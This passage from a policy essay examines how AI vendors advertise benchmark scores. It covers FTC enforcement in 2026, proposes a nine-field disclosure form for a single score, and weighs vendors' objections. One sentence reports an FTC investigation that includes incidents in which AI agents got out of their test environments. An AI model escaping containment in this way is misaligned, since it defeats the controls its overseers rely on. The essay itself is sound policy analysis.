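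Readers lack both the definition and the method behind OpenAI's 4.2% hallucination rate. The Texas terms bind only Pieces, but a buyer could copy them into a contract with any vendor.

### Enforcement in 2026

The Trump administration has narrowed what the FTC does about AI, but the agency can still act on claims about performance. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 required the FTC to review investigations and orders that might burden innovation. That December, the FTC cancelled an order against Rytr, a writing tool that could produce fake reviews. The case concerned what customers might do with the tool, not a claim about its accuracy. Holland & Knight (2026) describe a "dual approach", in which the FTC has cut back enforcement over what AI products can do but still pursues false statements about them. Another post from the law firm, *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later* (Fleischaker,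 2026), finds that scrutiny of misleading AI claims has increased and that the advertising industry's watchdogs have joined in.

The FTC's cases this year bear this out, although they involve claims quite different from benchmark scores. The agency resolved cases against Growth Cave in January and Air AI in March. Everything-PR (2026) notes that the largest judgments in this group of cases concerned promises about earnings. In May, the FTC took action against the marketing company CMG and others over AI-related claims to business customers. DLA Piper (2026) sees this as further evidence that the agency will protect businesses as well as individual consumers. That matters here because many of the biggest buyers of AI models are firms.

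On 1 July, the FTC published a draft policy on the "suppression of accuracy" in AI systems. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that the policy concerns developers who alter a model's answers to comply with state laws. Its name could mislead buyers, because it wouldn't require anyone to prove an accuracy figure.

The FTC has also opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR. According to Zweifel-Keegan, the investigation reportedly focuses on controls over AI agents, the handling of consumers' data, and incidents in which agents got out of their test environments. None of these cases or inquiries challenges a benchmark score in a launch announcement.

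Such a challenge would be difficult because "96.0% on GPQA Diamond", with a footnote about effort, is a claim about a named test, and it is true if the vendor ran the test as described. Workado, by contrast, promised 98% accuracy on its customers' kind of text, which was a claim about the product in use. Courts usually treat a boast such as "the world's most intelligent model" as puffery, too vague for anyone to rely on. The law is strongest when a vendor turns a test result into a promise about the customer's own work. For example, a reseller who claims, based on an MRCR score, that a model reads million-token contracts with 96% accuracy would be taking a real legal risk.

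### A disclosure for one score

A better rule would require vendors to publish the necessary facts beside the score at launch. The example below is for a hypothetical vendor that advertises "80% on a coding benchmark".

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Solves 80.0% of a set of small repairs to Python projects (benchmark version 2) |
| Model | Version of 20 November 2026, public developer interface, normal safeguards on |
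| Effort | Max; the default setting, medium, scores 70.2% |
| Harness | The vendor's own, published online, with one attempt per task and no web access; the official harness gives 78.1% |
| Runs | Average of three full runs (79.0%, 80.0% and 81.0%); the vendor also scored four other candidate versions |
| Error | Standard error of 1.8 points |
| Exclusions | 20 of the 500 tasks, which would not run; counting them as failures gives 76.8% |
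| Fallback | A weaker model took over on 5% of tasks; counting those as failures gives 77.5% |
| Known flaws | Outside auditors judged 12% of tasks faulty; on the 80 tasks newer than the training data, the model scores 60% |

Wherever the vendor made a choice that could have raised the score, the entry gives the result of the other choice. A footnote such as "we used our own harness" warns readers that the harness may have affected the score, but not by how much. The 78.1% figure shows that the harness made little difference here, while effort made a large one.

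The model solves 84% of the 400 older tasks and 60% of the 80 newer ones, a gap of about four combined standard errors. Whatever the cause, a buyer whose own code is new to the model should expect a success rate closer to 60% than 80%, and a lower one at medium effort.

The same form would have improved several real announcements. OpenAI would have had to print Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score on the standard harness beside the 99.9%, and anyone quoting Fable 5's GPQA Diamond score would have had to add its much lower score without fallback. Meta would have had to use the second row to name the version of Maverick that earned its leaderboard rating.

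### What each rule would catch

The next table compares this draft with the existing rules. "Yes" means a buyer who read the required disclosure would probably notice the problem.

| Rule | Covers ordinary scores? | Does the score reproduce? | Does the test measure what its name says? | Is the served model the one scored? | Does it carry over to the user's work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model cards | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |
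| STREAM | No, chemical and biological tests only | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Transparency Index | Only as part of a company's grade | Partly | No | Partly | No |
| Audit trail | Yes, for coding | Partly | Yes | No | No |
| EU AI Act and Code | Barely; the main testing duties are for severe risks | No | No | No | No |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | No, catastrophic risks only | No | No | No | No |
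| White House Accord | No, safety controls only | No | No | No | No |
| False-advertising law | Yes | Only after a case | Only after a case | Only after a case | Only after a case |
| Texas terms for Pieces | Yes, for one company | Partly | Yes | No | Partly |
| Draft disclosure | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |

The three rows of "No" apply to ordinary performance scores. Those rules may work well for the dangers their drafters had in mind.

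False-advertising law is the only binding rule in the table that can reach all four problems, but it helps buyers late, if at all. The draft disclosure helps sooner, but a vendor can't fully answer the last question in any disclosure, because it doesn't know the buyer's work. It can only describe the tasks it tested plainly enough for the buyer to spot a mismatch. For example, the line "tested on research abstracts" would have warned Workado's customers.

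The draft also wouldn't show which other benchmarks the vendor tried and left out, or stop a dishonest vendor from filling it with false numbers. False-advertising law could help with the false numbers, because nine specific statements are much easier to prove wrong than one vague claim.

### Objections

Vendors would probably object first to the cost. A launch table like Astra's has 40 rows, so nine fields for each would make 360 entries. The vendor already has most of this information, and calculating a standard error costs nothing. The main new expense is an extra run at the default setting. ARC Prize paid $19,300 for a medium-effort run of Astra on ARC-AGI-3, one of the most expensive tests. If all 40 rows cost that much, the total would be $772,000. OpenAI could easily afford that, but a university laboratory could not. The rule should therefore apply only to scores that a company uses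 to sell a product, and small developers should be able to write "not measured" in the fields that need extra runs.

Another objection is that disclosure could leak the test. This is a serious concern for the full audit trail, because a list of faulty tasks with explanations might reveal the answers, and future models could train on it. The short form avoids most of this risk by giving counts and scores without the questions. The owner of a private benchmark can publish the share of faulty tasks and withhold the details. Outsiders then have to trust the owner's count, which is worse than being able to check it but better than having no count.

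Vendors may also say that their harnesses are trade secrets. Some harnesses contain valuable work, and a vendor shouldn't have to publish its code. But it can still state the number of attempts, the time limit and whether the model had web access, as OpenAI often does in footnotes. If the harness stays private, the official-harness score matters more, because it is the score that outsiders can check and customers without the vendor's tools can expect.

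The hardest objection to answer is that people can complete a form accurately and reveal very little, as some evaluators have done with the AEF-1 checklist on conflicts of interest. A vendor could write only "some tasks may contain errors" under known flaws. Requiring numbers helps, because others can test a figure like "12% of tasks". Spot checks would help more. A regulator or large customer could pick one advertised score in twenty and ask for the records behind it, using the list in the Workado order. If a vendor misreports a tenth of its 40 scores, a random check of two would find at least one bad score about 19% of the time, and a check of five would do so about 43% of the time. Over several launches a year, a careless vendor would probably get caught.
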